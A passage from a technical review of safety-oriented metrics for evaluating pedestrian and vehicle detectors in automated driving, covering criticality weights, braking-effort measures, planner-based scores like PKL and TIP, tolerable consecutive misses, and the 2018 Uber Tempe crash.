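EPSM penalises the first fatal miss far more than weighted recall does, and unlike a veto, it scores one miss differently from ten. But that penalty shrinks as the number of people grows, from 0.42 with 20 people to 0.14 with 100.

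In a simulated junction scene, a detector misses a car approaching from the left that will hit the vehicle. The object score falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. Across 4,995 frames from simulated accidents, F1 averaged 0.97 and the object score 0.70. Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the detections with a statistical model of a sensor so they could control the errors. The results show that the metric reacts to dangerous misses as intended, but provide no evidence about real detectors.

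An evaluator can also avoid choosing between a sum and a veto by reporting both the count of critical misses, which no number of successes can reduce, and weighted recall, which can rank detectors that have the same number of critical misses. However, someone must decide where to set the threshold for a critical miss.

### The child who runs out

All of these weights depend on a prediction of how people will move. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a child is standing on the pavement 20 m ahead, 3 m from the vehicle's lane. The time to collision is infinite, so a weight based on it is zero. The child then runs into the road at 3 m/s, enters the lane after one second, and is still crossing when the vehicle arrives a second later. When the weight rises, the vehicle is already closer than its stopping distance of 27 m. The detector could have missed the child in every earlier frame,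 when there was still time to slow down, without losing any points.

The object criticality model would do better here, because it gives weight to anyone who is near the vehicle or whom the vehicle will pass closely. EPSM instead gives a pedestrian the full criticality of 1 if the vehicle is within a radius equal to the distance the person would cover in four seconds at their current speed. That radius is about 5 to 6 m at normal walking speed, but zero for a child standing still.

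*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) measured how well such rules identify critical pedestrians, again in simulated accidents. Recall is the share of critical pedestrians that a rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged pedestrians who are critical.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
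|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 99% | 2.9% |
| Time to accident, a related measure | 9% | 97% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas | 61% | 28% |
| The study's own pedestrian metric | 96% | 45% |

Their metric estimates the area a pedestrian could reach at 2.8 m/s, which they call fast walking, though a running child can be faster. The area extends in every direction, and slightly further forward because turning round takes time. A pedestrian is critical if this area overlaps the area the vehicle could reach. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance is also critical.

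The comparison favours the new metric because Gamerdinger and colleagues created the labels themselves, as no standard definition of criticality exists. They based the labels partly on a combination of existing rules and partly on a geometric test that, like their metric, allows for pedestrians moving in any direction. The metric still failed to flag more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical.

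Allowing for every possible movement makes too many people critical. A person moving at 2.8 m/s can cover 11 m in four seconds, enough to get from either pavement into a vehicle's path on most city streets. Everyone in the crossing scene would then be critical, and with equal weights X would lead again. An evaluator with a recording of the whole scene could instead weight each person by what they did next. But then a child who happened to stay on the pavement would have no weight, and a detector that regularly missed such children would lose points only in the rare recordings where one ran into the road.

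### Who sets the weights?

For now, whoever designs or applies the metric chooses the weights. Volk and colleagues obtained their factors of 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels, and the multipliers of 16 and 4 in EPSM are design choices too. The verbal ratings for the scores are also a matter of choice. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while the same range is "bad" on EPSM's scale, although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. On KITTI, the detector YOLOv3 found only 60% of the objects and scored 0.48, which is "good" on Volk and colleagues' scale.

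Some weights contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. To estimate severity for pedestrians, EPSM uses a statistical model of real accidents, in which the probability of death or serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

where V is the vehicle's speed, evidently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age. At 36 km/h this gives 67% for a person of 70 and 25% for a child of 8. On EPSM's severity scale these become about 0.53 and 0.20, so missing the child costs less than half as much as missing the older person in the same position. The model may well be right that older people are more easily injured, but many parents and regulators would reject the weighting. An evaluator could remove age from the formula, which would also be a value judgement.

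Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend deriving their three limits from the requirements of the application, since a motorway and a city street need different ones. This is sensible if the evaluator fixes the limits before the test. Critical average precision was generally higher than plain AP because it gives less weight to distant objects, which are harder to detect. For the two detectors examined most closely, it was highest with the tight limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s. A developer who could choose the limits after the test could therefore pick those that gave the highest score. A common standard doesn't seem close, since the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) predicts that its catalogue of measures will keep growing.

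### Results for separate groups

An evaluator can publish recall separately for near and distant people, for visible and hidden ones, for day and night, and for adults and children, and let readers apply their own weights. Separate results also show when a detector performs badly on one group, which an average can hide whether or not it is weighted.

Children are the clearest case. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, found that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found that all eight detectors it tested missed children significantly more often than adults, with an average difference in miss rate of 20.14%.

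Size probably explains part of the difference, since both children and the people whom all the detectors missed tended to have small boxes. A 1.1 m child at 20 m is as tall in pixels as a 1.7 m adult at 31 m, but the vehicle has only 20 m in which to stop for the child. The adult reaches Feifel and colleagues' foreground limit of 190 pixels at 22 m, and the child only at 14 m. A clearly visible child 18 m ahead therefore counts as background, although a vehicle at 30 km/h could not stop in time. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping people by distance in metres.

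Size does not explain every difference between groups. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* repeated its comparisons using only people more than 110 pixels tall, and the gaps for leg position and body orientation remained. The gaps also depend on the confidence threshold. The detector F2DNet missed people with their legs together more often than other people, by 2.9 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25 and by 10.8 points at 0.75. Groups therefore need to be compared at the threshold the vehicle will use.

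Sample size limits this approach. Three distance bands, three levels of occlusion, two lighting conditions and two age groups make 36 combinations, so a test with 1,000 people has an average of about 28 in each. With 28 people and a recall of 95%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, even if the misses are independent. Some combinations, such as children partly hidden at night, may have no one in them.

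### Choosing which frames to audit

Checking frames by hand is expensive, so developers may want to start with those most likely to contain dangerous misses. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for choosing them, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). A slice is a group of frames that share a risky condition. In a trial, the language model GPT-5.5 Thinking suggested conditions, and a manual review reduced these to six that software could recognise with little computation. Their weights, set by judgement, were people near or behind vehicles (0.23), night (0.19), small or distant people (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and motion blur (0.05). A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its conditions.

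Hüger applied this to 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving scenes, and selected three sets of 200 frames. A frame counted as a critical failure if the detector YOLOv8n missed at least one person in it and it belonged to at least one slice.

| How the 200 frames were chosen | Critical failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| By simple hand-written rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
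| By highest risk score | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Much of the jump from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice, so they could not count as critical failures whatever the detector missed in them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 eligible frames, and 68 frames in the sample were critical failures. So the detector missed someone in roughly nine out of ten eligible frames even without the ranking. Failures were easy to find with such a weak detector, so a better one would be a harder test of the protocol.

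Hüger chose the frames for their risk, so the miss rate of 87.3% is not an estimate of ordinary performance. Despite this selection, the rate is lower than the 95.5% in the random sample, because three of the six conditions (small people, people near vehicles, and crowds) come from the detector's own output. The software can tag a frame as containing a small pedestrian only if the detector reported one. Frames in which the detector found nobody could score only for darkness, glare or blur, so the highest-scoring frames were mostly ones in which it had found at least one person.

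Reweighting the selected frames cannot fix this, because low-scoring frames had no chance of being selected. Only the random sample estimates the miss rate for the whole collection. Even that estimate is weak evidence about production vehicles, since YOLOv8n is the smallest model in its family and the software shrank the images before detection.

The more serious safety problem is that the protocol can overlook a person walking alone whom the detector never reports, which is X's error with P1. Taking the tags from human labels, lidar or a second detector would reduce this risk. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the detector can share weaknesses, and requires evaluators to state which conditions the selected frames barely cover. In the trial, the 200 highest-scoring frames included two at night and none with glare, so they provide almost no evidence about either condition.

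## What would the error make the vehicle do?

An evaluator can estimate how an error would change the driving. One method calculates how hard the vehicle would have to brake because of the error. An engineer can compare that figure with what the brakes or the road allow, but can't do the same with a criticality weight of 0.7, which has no physical meaning. Another method runs the planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then compares the two plans.

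### Braking effort

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues) measures missed objects by the hard braking they could force later, and phantom objects by the needless braking they could cause.

Their measure for misses is the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR). Suppose a stationary person is a distance R ahead of a vehicle travelling at speed v, and the vehicle needs a time t to react. It covers v·t before the brakes act, which leaves R − v·t for stopping. At a constant deceleration a, stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a). Setting the two distances equal and solving for a gives

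a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 s, in which a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 3 m. For P1 in the crossing scene, the braking demand is therefore 10²/(2 × (12 − 3)) = 5.6 m/s². If the missed object is moving, the calculation also includes its speed and acceleration. The MDR is the highest demand among the frames where the detector misses the object, capped at 10 m/s², about the limit for emergency braking.

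For phantoms they use False Speed Reduction (FSR), which multiplies the average braking demand by the time the phantom lasts:

FSR = (number of frames × time between frames) × average a

The result is roughly the speed the vehicle would lose by braking for something that isn't there. Kaul and colleagues sort both measures into four bands.

| Severity | MDR of a miss (m/s²) | FSR of a phantom (m/s) |
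|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Critical | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Imminent | above 6 | above 5 |

X's miss of P1 is therefore critical. If X misses P1 for another tenth of a second, the vehicle will be a metre closer and the demand will rise to 6.3 m/s², which counts as imminent. After 0.4 s, the demand reaches the cap. The road may be too slippery for the vehicle to meet even the current demand. With the cautious friction coefficient of 0.3 that Feifel and colleagues use, a vehicle can brake at only 2.9 m/s², so it could no longer stop for P1 even if X detected P1 now.

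Y missed the three people on the far pavement, but these misses have no consequences because the people are outside the vehicle's path. The formula can't show this because R measures only distance along the road. A separate test, the collision gate, has to remove objects the vehicle will not meet.

FSR highlights phantoms that look harmless in any single frame. In one recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at about 8 m/s for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², yet the FSR was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. But FSR can also mislead because it emphasizes duration. One phantom lasted 24 frames with a demand of 1.5 m/s² and had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another lasted three frames with a demand of 6.4 m/s² and had an FSR of only 9.5 m/s, although it would be more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

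FSR is also not a literal loss of speed, because the calculation starts from the recorded speed in every frame, as if the vehicle had not yet slowed down. A phantom can therefore accumulate the maximum demand of 10 m/s² for a whole 20-second scene, which gives 200 m/s (720 km/h), the largest value in the study.

A third measure estimates how sharply the vehicle would have to swerve. If P1 is 60 cm wide and the vehicle is 1.8 m wide and leaves a gap of 50 cm, it must move 1.7 m sideways in the 0.9 s that remain after the reaction time. That takes a lateral acceleration of 4.2 m/s², which is in the study's top band for steering. The braking and steering needed can differ greatly. One missed car had an MDR at the cap, but a lateral acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough to steer around it if the next lane was free.

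### Three detection systems compared by effort

Kaul and colleagues tested three systems that detect and track objects. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The recordings came from nuScenes, which has labels twice a second, and Argoverse 2, which has them ten times a second. In each frame, the software matched a detection with a labelled object if their centres were no more than 2 m apart. It then joined errors on the same object into tracks. The table shows the results for cars on nuScenes.

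| System | Phantom tracks | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed tracks | Missed tracks with an MDR of at least 4 m/s² | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 696 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 764 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 919 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer false positives than CenterPoint but caused about 50% more needless braking, because its false positives lasted longer. A count of false positives would have ranked AB3DMOT as the better of the two. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint produced more false positives and caused more needless braking.

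MDR changed the comparison much less. The average MDR per missed car was between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² for every system on both datasets, so total MDR ranks the systems in the same order as the number of missed tracks. MDR is more useful for picking out individual errors. Across systems, datasets and measures, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the criticality thresholds, so an engineer with limited time could leave those until last.

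Many of the errors above the thresholds are not dangerous either. About 90% of the missed-car tracks on nuScenes with a critical MDR were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. This happens because the collision gate admits an object if the areas it and the vehicle could reach within five seconds overlap. The gate ignores lanes and road boundaries, so it lets through 98% of all missed tracks, including cars on the opposite side of the road. Such a gate could also admit the people on the far pavement. At 45 m the formula gives them 1.2 m/s², which is in the safe band, but if Y kept missing them as the vehicle drove past, the figure would rise to the cap.

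Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter gate that extrapolates one path for each object and checks whether the two outlines collide. It kept only 2% of the missed tracks and reduced the number with a critical MDR from 2,946 to 47. Neither number is an estimate of real danger, because the strict gate can drop a car about to turn into the vehicle's path or a child standing at the kerb.

The matching rule also causes false alarms. If a detector places an object 2.1 m from its true position, the object counts as missed and can receive a high MDR, although a planner could probably cope with the error. All three systems ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which gives each a different balance of misses and phantoms. The tests covered only cars and trucks, so they provide no evidence about pedestrians, who can stop or turn within a step. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find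 errors worth examining, but not as a replacement for tests in which the vehicle acts on its detections.

### Planning twice

MDR assumes that the vehicle's only response is to brake in a straight line. A real planner can slow down early, change lanes or wait. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, include these responses by running a planner twice on the same scene, first with the labelled objects and then with the detected ones. The planner is a neural network that outputs a probability for each place the vehicle might be at several moments in the near future. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

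PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

Here A is the detector, s is the sensor data up to the present time t, and A(s) is the detector's list of objects. The labelled objects are o*, and x_{t+Δ} is the vehicle's position a time Δ from now. The first p is thus the planner's forecast of where the vehicle will be if it knows the true objects, and the second is the forecast from the detector's list. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

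D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and large if Q gives very little probability to something that is likely under P. PKL adds up the divergences at quarter-second steps over about four seconds, and lower scores are better.

For a simplified example, suppose the vehicle in the crossing scene can be in only two places two seconds from now, either stopped short of P1 or beyond P1. With the true objects, the planner gives these probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. X's list contains nobody in the lane, so the probabilities become, say, 0.05 and 0.95, and the divergence is

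0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) = 2.84

Y's list includes P1. Even if the three missing people shift the probabilities slightly, to 0.97 and 0.03, the divergence is only 0.002. PKL therefore ranks Y far above X without anyone having to choose a weight for P1.

The planner's weights come from data instead. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, so it learned which objects matter from how drivers behaved around them. When they deleted five vehicles at a time from the labels, PKL rose more if the vehicles were near or fast, whereas the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed about the same. To compare PKL with people's judgement, they showed online workers pairs of short animations of the same scene with different detection errors and asked which set of errors was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed, and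 79% of the 730 answers agreed with PKL. This is evidence about what people consider dangerous more than about what causes collisions, and some comments suggested that the workers had not fully understood the task.

Errors about pedestrians can also have no effect on PKL when the pedestrians don't affect the plan. In the scene where one detector had its best PKL, the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and the detector reported several people who weren't there. Missing real people would have affected the score just as little, since the vehicle was going to wait anyway. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomous taxi needs to detect people on the pavement, and they propose using PKL alongside other metrics.

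### Comparing costs instead of plans

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that PKL uses only the planner's output. Many planners assign each possible action a utility, which is lower if the action leads to a collision, hard braking or lost time, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. An error can change these utilities greatly without changing which action the planner chooses.

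Their metric, TIP, measures the change in utilities. Let a* be the best action given the true objects and a any alternative. The preference score is the planner's margin in favour of a*, given a description q of the scene:

ξ(q; a*, a) = EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a)

where EU is expected utility. TIP compares this margin for the detector's output q with the margin for the true scene p, and takes the alternative for which it shrinks most:

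TIP = min over a of [ ξ(q; a*, a) − ξ(p; a*, a) ]

A score of zero means that the error did not weaken the case for the best action, and more negative scores are worse.

In the crossing scene, suppose hard braking has a utility of −5, while driving on has a utility of −100 if someone is in the lane and 0 if the lane is clear. Given the truth, the utility of braking is 95 higher than that of driving on. Given X's list, it is 5 lower, so TIP is −100. Y's list changes neither utility, so TIP is zero.

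TIP and PKL can differ widely when an error barely changes the vehicle's positions. Li and Yang compared the two metrics, reversing the sign of PKL so that zero is the best score on both. They added phantom vehicles to a recording, one on each side of the vehicle's path. The vehicle still went straight, and PKL was −0.248. TIP was −61.654, because the planner now rated driving straight as a close pass between two obstacles. In a real recording, their detector reported a phantom directly ahead of the vehicle, which was moving slowly and already braking gently. PKL was −0.802, since the vehicle's positions hardly changed. TIP was −115.42, and the phantom would have made the vehicle brake with a violent jerk. The two scales are not comparable, but the detector averaged −8.1 on PKL and −10.5 on TIP, so this error was about a tenth of the average on PKL and eleven times the average on TIP.

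The jerk is stronger evidence for TIP than the phantoms are, because it is a real effect that PKL barely detected. The phantoms on either side did not change the driving, so a large penalty for them makes sense only as a warning that the vehicle came close to making a wrong decision. Such warnings are useful to developers, but an evaluator shouldn't count them as failures on the road.

Another experiment shows that missing a nearer obstacle isn't always worse. A vehicle travelling at 14 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle that the detector misses. Its planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, so it needs about 30 m to stop. TIP is worst when the obstacle is 30 m away. At 20 or 25 m the vehicle would hit the obstacle even if the detector reported it, so the miss makes less difference. PKL gets steadily worse as the obstacle gets nearer, as MDR would. For pedestrians, TIP's ranking depends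 on whether the planner's utilities account for impact speed. A vehicle that starts braking 20 m away still hits the person, but at about 22 km/h instead of 50, and the lower speed can save the person's life.

### The dependence on one planner

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) argues that a score like PKL depends on the quality of the planner as well as the detector. A worse score may mean that the detector made a more serious error or that the planner overreacted to a small one. The paper adds that most real vehicles do not use neural planners like the one in PKL.

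Later experiments confirm that the choice of planner matters. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution versions of each image and passed both outputs to several planners, including a simple braking controller and the neural planner behind PKL. The change in resolution affected both of these planners' scores in 79 nuScenes frames, and in 40 of those it helped one planner and harmed the other. The neural planner's score measured how far its path deviated from the recorded one, which isn't a direct measure of safety. On another dataset, the change affected the safety score of the planner PDM-Closed in 45 of 1,440 situations, but it affected the score of IDM, a classic car-following model, in only five.

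A bad planner can also hide bad detections. If a planner ignored pedestrians, its plan would be the same whether or not P1 was on the list, and X would get a perfect score. A planner that drove at walking pace down every street would also give X a perfect score. This second score would be fair, because a vehicle that slow could stop for P1 after a late detection, but it would no longer apply once the developers let the vehicle go faster.

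Li and Yang accept the dependence. They say developers should verify the planner before using it to judge a detector, and should compare scores only if the same planner produced them. Their own planner averaged 111 miles between human interventions in city road tests. By their account, PKL's planner was validated on less than 200 miles of driving in total. An evaluator can also check a planner by deleting each labelled person in turn, as Philion and colleagues did with vehicles. If deleting P1 doesn't change the plan, the planner is unsuitable for judging the detector.

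For a company that wants to know whether its own vehicle is safe, it is an advantage if the evaluation depends on the vehicle's planner, because the detector and planner will operate together on the road. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that uses this dependence. It inserts hypothetical objects into a scene to find the regions where an object would change what a particular planner must do, then concentrates image processing there. When the regions were calculated for the planner in use, the method identified braking and warning episodes about as well as processing the whole image did, with between 3.6 and 5.1 times fewer pixels. The regions need recalculating whenever the planner changes.

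Because a public benchmark has to serve many planners, Ivanovic and Pavone propose a cost function that isn't tied to any particular one. It adds up terms for leaving the lane, steering and braking effort, and closeness to other road users, with weights learned from recordings of human drivers. The gradient of the cost with respect to a road user's position shows how strongly that road user influences good driving. In one example, two forecasts of an oncoming vehicle's path were equally inaccurate, but the gradient was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the self-driving vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away from it.

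To apply this to detection, they require a more accurate position for objects with a large gradient. This doesn't change the penalty for an outright miss. P1 has no box, so X loses as much for missing P1 as for missing anyone else, unless the evaluator also weights misses by the gradient. Another weakness, Li and Yang point out, is that a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the cost of being at distance d from an object is 1/d. The gradient method estimates that an error from 2 m to 2.5 m changes the cost by 0.125 and an error from 1 m to 0.9 m changes it by 0.1, so it rates the first error as worse. But the actual changes are 0.10 and 0.11, so the second error is worse.

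Testing a detector with several planners would show how much the result depends on the planner, but simulating sensor data and running a large network on every frame takes a lot of computing time. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) replaces the detector with a small network that imitates its errors. From each object's position, speed, size and degree of occlusion, the small network predicts whether the detector would find the object and how far off the reported position would be. This cut computing time by a factor of 20, and developers can reuse the small network with any number of planners. However, it never produces phantom objects, and it treats each object separately, so it may not reproduce cases in which glare or rain makes the detector miss several people at once.

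Some researchers evaluate errors without a planner, as Liao and colleagues do with their box-coverage rules. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) changes average precision to distinguish safe from unsafe errors by the clearance a vehicle needs to avoid a collision. The method first removes occluded objects from the test, on the grounds that they matter less for planning. This is a serious drawback for evaluating pedestrian detection, because a child behind a parked van may step out a second later.

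### When a changed plan is no worse

PKL penalises any change of plan, including harmless ones. Li and Yang give the example of a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side. If an error makes it go left instead of right, its path changes a lot but nothing bad happens. In another of their examples, an error moves the path only slightly, but the vehicle hits a traffic cone.

The most direct answer is to take the plan made from the detector's output and score it against the objects actually present. Regret is how much worse that plan scores than the best available plan, which shows how much the error harmed the decision. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) tested a regret metric in a toy demonstration with a simulated robot heading for a goal. Regret was very low while the sensor was accurate and much higher in both settings where it failed. The table compares the three measures on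 errors discussed above.

| Error | PKL | TIP | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X misses P1 | large | large | large |
| Y misses the people on the far pavement | near zero | near zero | zero |
| Phantoms on both sides, same path | near zero | large | zero |
| Passing an obstacle on the other side, equally safely | large | small | near zero |

Regret comes closest to measuring the harm an error does at that moment, but someone must again decide how many needless stops are as bad as one collision.

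Cong and Luong score decisions this way by comparing each planner's response with the true scene. Their braking controller considers the objects in a corridor 2.4 m wide and chooses between keeping its speed, slowing down and braking hard. Its loss rises if it brakes too little, brakes without need or changes its command. When the more compute-intensive detection changed the loss, the change was for the worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the planner and dataset. In one frame, the high-resolution version improved recall by finding a bus that the other had missed, but it placed the bus in the vehicle's path instead of to the side, so the controller braked hard without need.

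Those percentages don't reflect how much each case changed the loss. In the main nuScenes test with the braking controller, 40% of the changes were harmful, yet high resolution still reduced the total loss by 16%. On a larger set of 850 scenes, 47% were harmful and the total loss hardly changed. In the smaller tests, 73% to 96% of the harm came from needless braking, while on the larger set 60% came from braking too little, which is the more dangerous error.

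All of these scores evaluate a single decision. A vehicle makes a new plan many times a second, so it may correct a bad plan before anything happens, or a series of slightly late plans may add up to a collision. Cong and Luong ran 70 simulations to see whether the sign of the single-step score matched the sign of the change in safety over the next eight seconds. The signs matched in 57% of the simulations (95% confidence interval 41% to 73%), which is compatible with chance.

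## How many missed detections can the whole system tolerate?

A vehicle approaching a pedestrian usually takes dozens of images of them before it has to brake. If the detector misses the person in one image, it may find them in the next, a tenth of a second later, and a tracker may estimate their position in the meantime. Several misses in a row are more dangerous because the vehicle keeps its speed while it runs out of room to brake.

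The length of run a vehicle can afford depends on where the person first becomes visible. Suppose that happens at a distance R, the vehicle travels at speed v, needs a reaction time t and can brake at a, and its camera takes f images a second. Stopping takes v·t + v²/(2a), so the detector can miss the person in

N = f · (R − v·t − v²/(2a)) / v

consecutive frames, rounded down. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 11.3 m to stop. If the camera takes ten images a second, the detector can miss someone who becomes visible at 40 m in 28 frames. For a child who steps out from behind a van 13 m ahead, it can miss one frame. For P1, who is 12 m ahead in the crossing scene, it can't miss any.

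Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that a requirement to detect pedestrians should also state how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. A miss rate averaged over all frames cannot express this limit.

### Nine misses to lose a car, five more to hit it

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) builds a safety case around a car stopped ahead of the vehicle. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. Both numbers come from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which calculates them for a vehicle whose lidar detector runs ten times a second.

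That vehicle travels at 40 km/h and starts to brake gently about 35 m from the stopped car. In the worst case, the tracker drops the car when the vehicle is 19.65 m away and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. The road then appears clear, so the planner accelerates as hard as it can. After 0.48 seconds the vehicle is moving at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, which is barely enough for emergency braking. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. Adding the nine frames that the tracker bridges gives a total of 14.

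The whole system tolerates fewer misses if the tracker is slow to restore a car it has dropped. Suppose the tracker waits for three detections in a row before restoring the car. Nine misses, two detections, another miss and two more detections would then keep the car off the planner's list for five frames, with only ten misses.

To connect missed frames with crashes, Salay and colleagues split the probability of a crash into three factors:

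P(crash) ≤ P(crash | pattern, situation) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation)

The situation is an approach to a stopped car, assumed to happen every 500 m. The pattern is at least 14 missed frames during the approach, consecutive or not. The first factor is set to 1, which cautiously treats every such pattern as ending in a crash, although two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless.

Only the middle factor depends on the detector. Salay and colleagues tested the lidar detector PointPillars on KITTI frames and counted only misses of the car directly ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. They replaced these rates with upper confidence limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. Stopping from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames, so if misses are independent and p is the miss rate per frame,

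P(at least 14 misses) ≤ Σ C(55, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(55−l), for l from 14 to 55

This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. The total, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, or at most one crash in about 5,000 km.

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for nearly nine tenths of that total because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. Testing more crowded frames could greatly lower the estimated risk without any change to the detector.

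The assumption that misses are independent is more troubling. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. If it missed one stopped car in a thousand for the whole approach, the crash rate would be at least ten times their bound, even if it detected all the others.

Salvi and colleagues repeat the calculation for a camera detector but treat every image with a missed car ahead as a crash. Their limit on the miss rate is 23%, which implies a crash about every 2 km. This limit seems high even for a cautious figure, since the detector missed a car ahead in only about 0.5% of images in their separate test of a monitor. The assumption errs on the safe side, but it leaves out the analysis of nine plus five frames. They had little alternative because their test data were single images from different drives, which cannot show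 how long a miss lasts.

### Detected for five seconds, with no predicted path into the lane

A system can also lose track of a person its sensors have detected. In March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. It then classified her as a bicycle, switched to "other" once more, and returned to bicycle.

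Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Estimating speed and direction requires positions from different times, so after each change the software treated her as an object with no past movement. The software treated objects in the class "other" as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, even though she was walking steadily into the vehicle's path.

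The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The vehicle was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian. The board named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, as she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

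Recall would have described this failure badly. The detector never classified her as a pedestrian, so its recall for her would be zero if a match requires the correct class and nearly 100% if any class counts. Neither figure shows that the software kept discarding the record of her movement. An evaluator could measure that directly by recording the longest time the planner had a continuous track of each person.

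### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Salay and colleagues measured a detector's performance and calculated the risk from it. Pai started with an acceptable risk and calculated the miss rate it allows on a single image, for the system that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs.

The safety assessment rates a faulty alert as minor because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Aviation rules allow such a failure 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the objective for the component is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

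The next step is to work out how many images the detector gets. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, an aircraft needs about 66 m to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. The detector has to find signs from 85 m away. This leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the detector produces 12 results.

Software then combines the 12 results and confirms the sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order. The system therefore fails if seven or more are misses. With independent misses at a rate of p per image,

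P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

This reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9 in tests. At a miss rate of 0.1, the system fails about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, a quarter of the objective. At 0.2, it fails about 4 × 10⁻³ of the time, which is twenty times the objective and nearly 80 times the failure rate at 0.1.

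The tolerable miss rate depends on the confirmation threshold. With the same formula, requiring five detections would allow a miss rate of about 17%, and requiring seven would allow about 8%. A lower threshold also makes it easier for phantoms to trigger an alert. Pai leaves phantoms out of the calculation and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

An earlier study of the same system used an approximate formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five. With those values, the formula above gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective.

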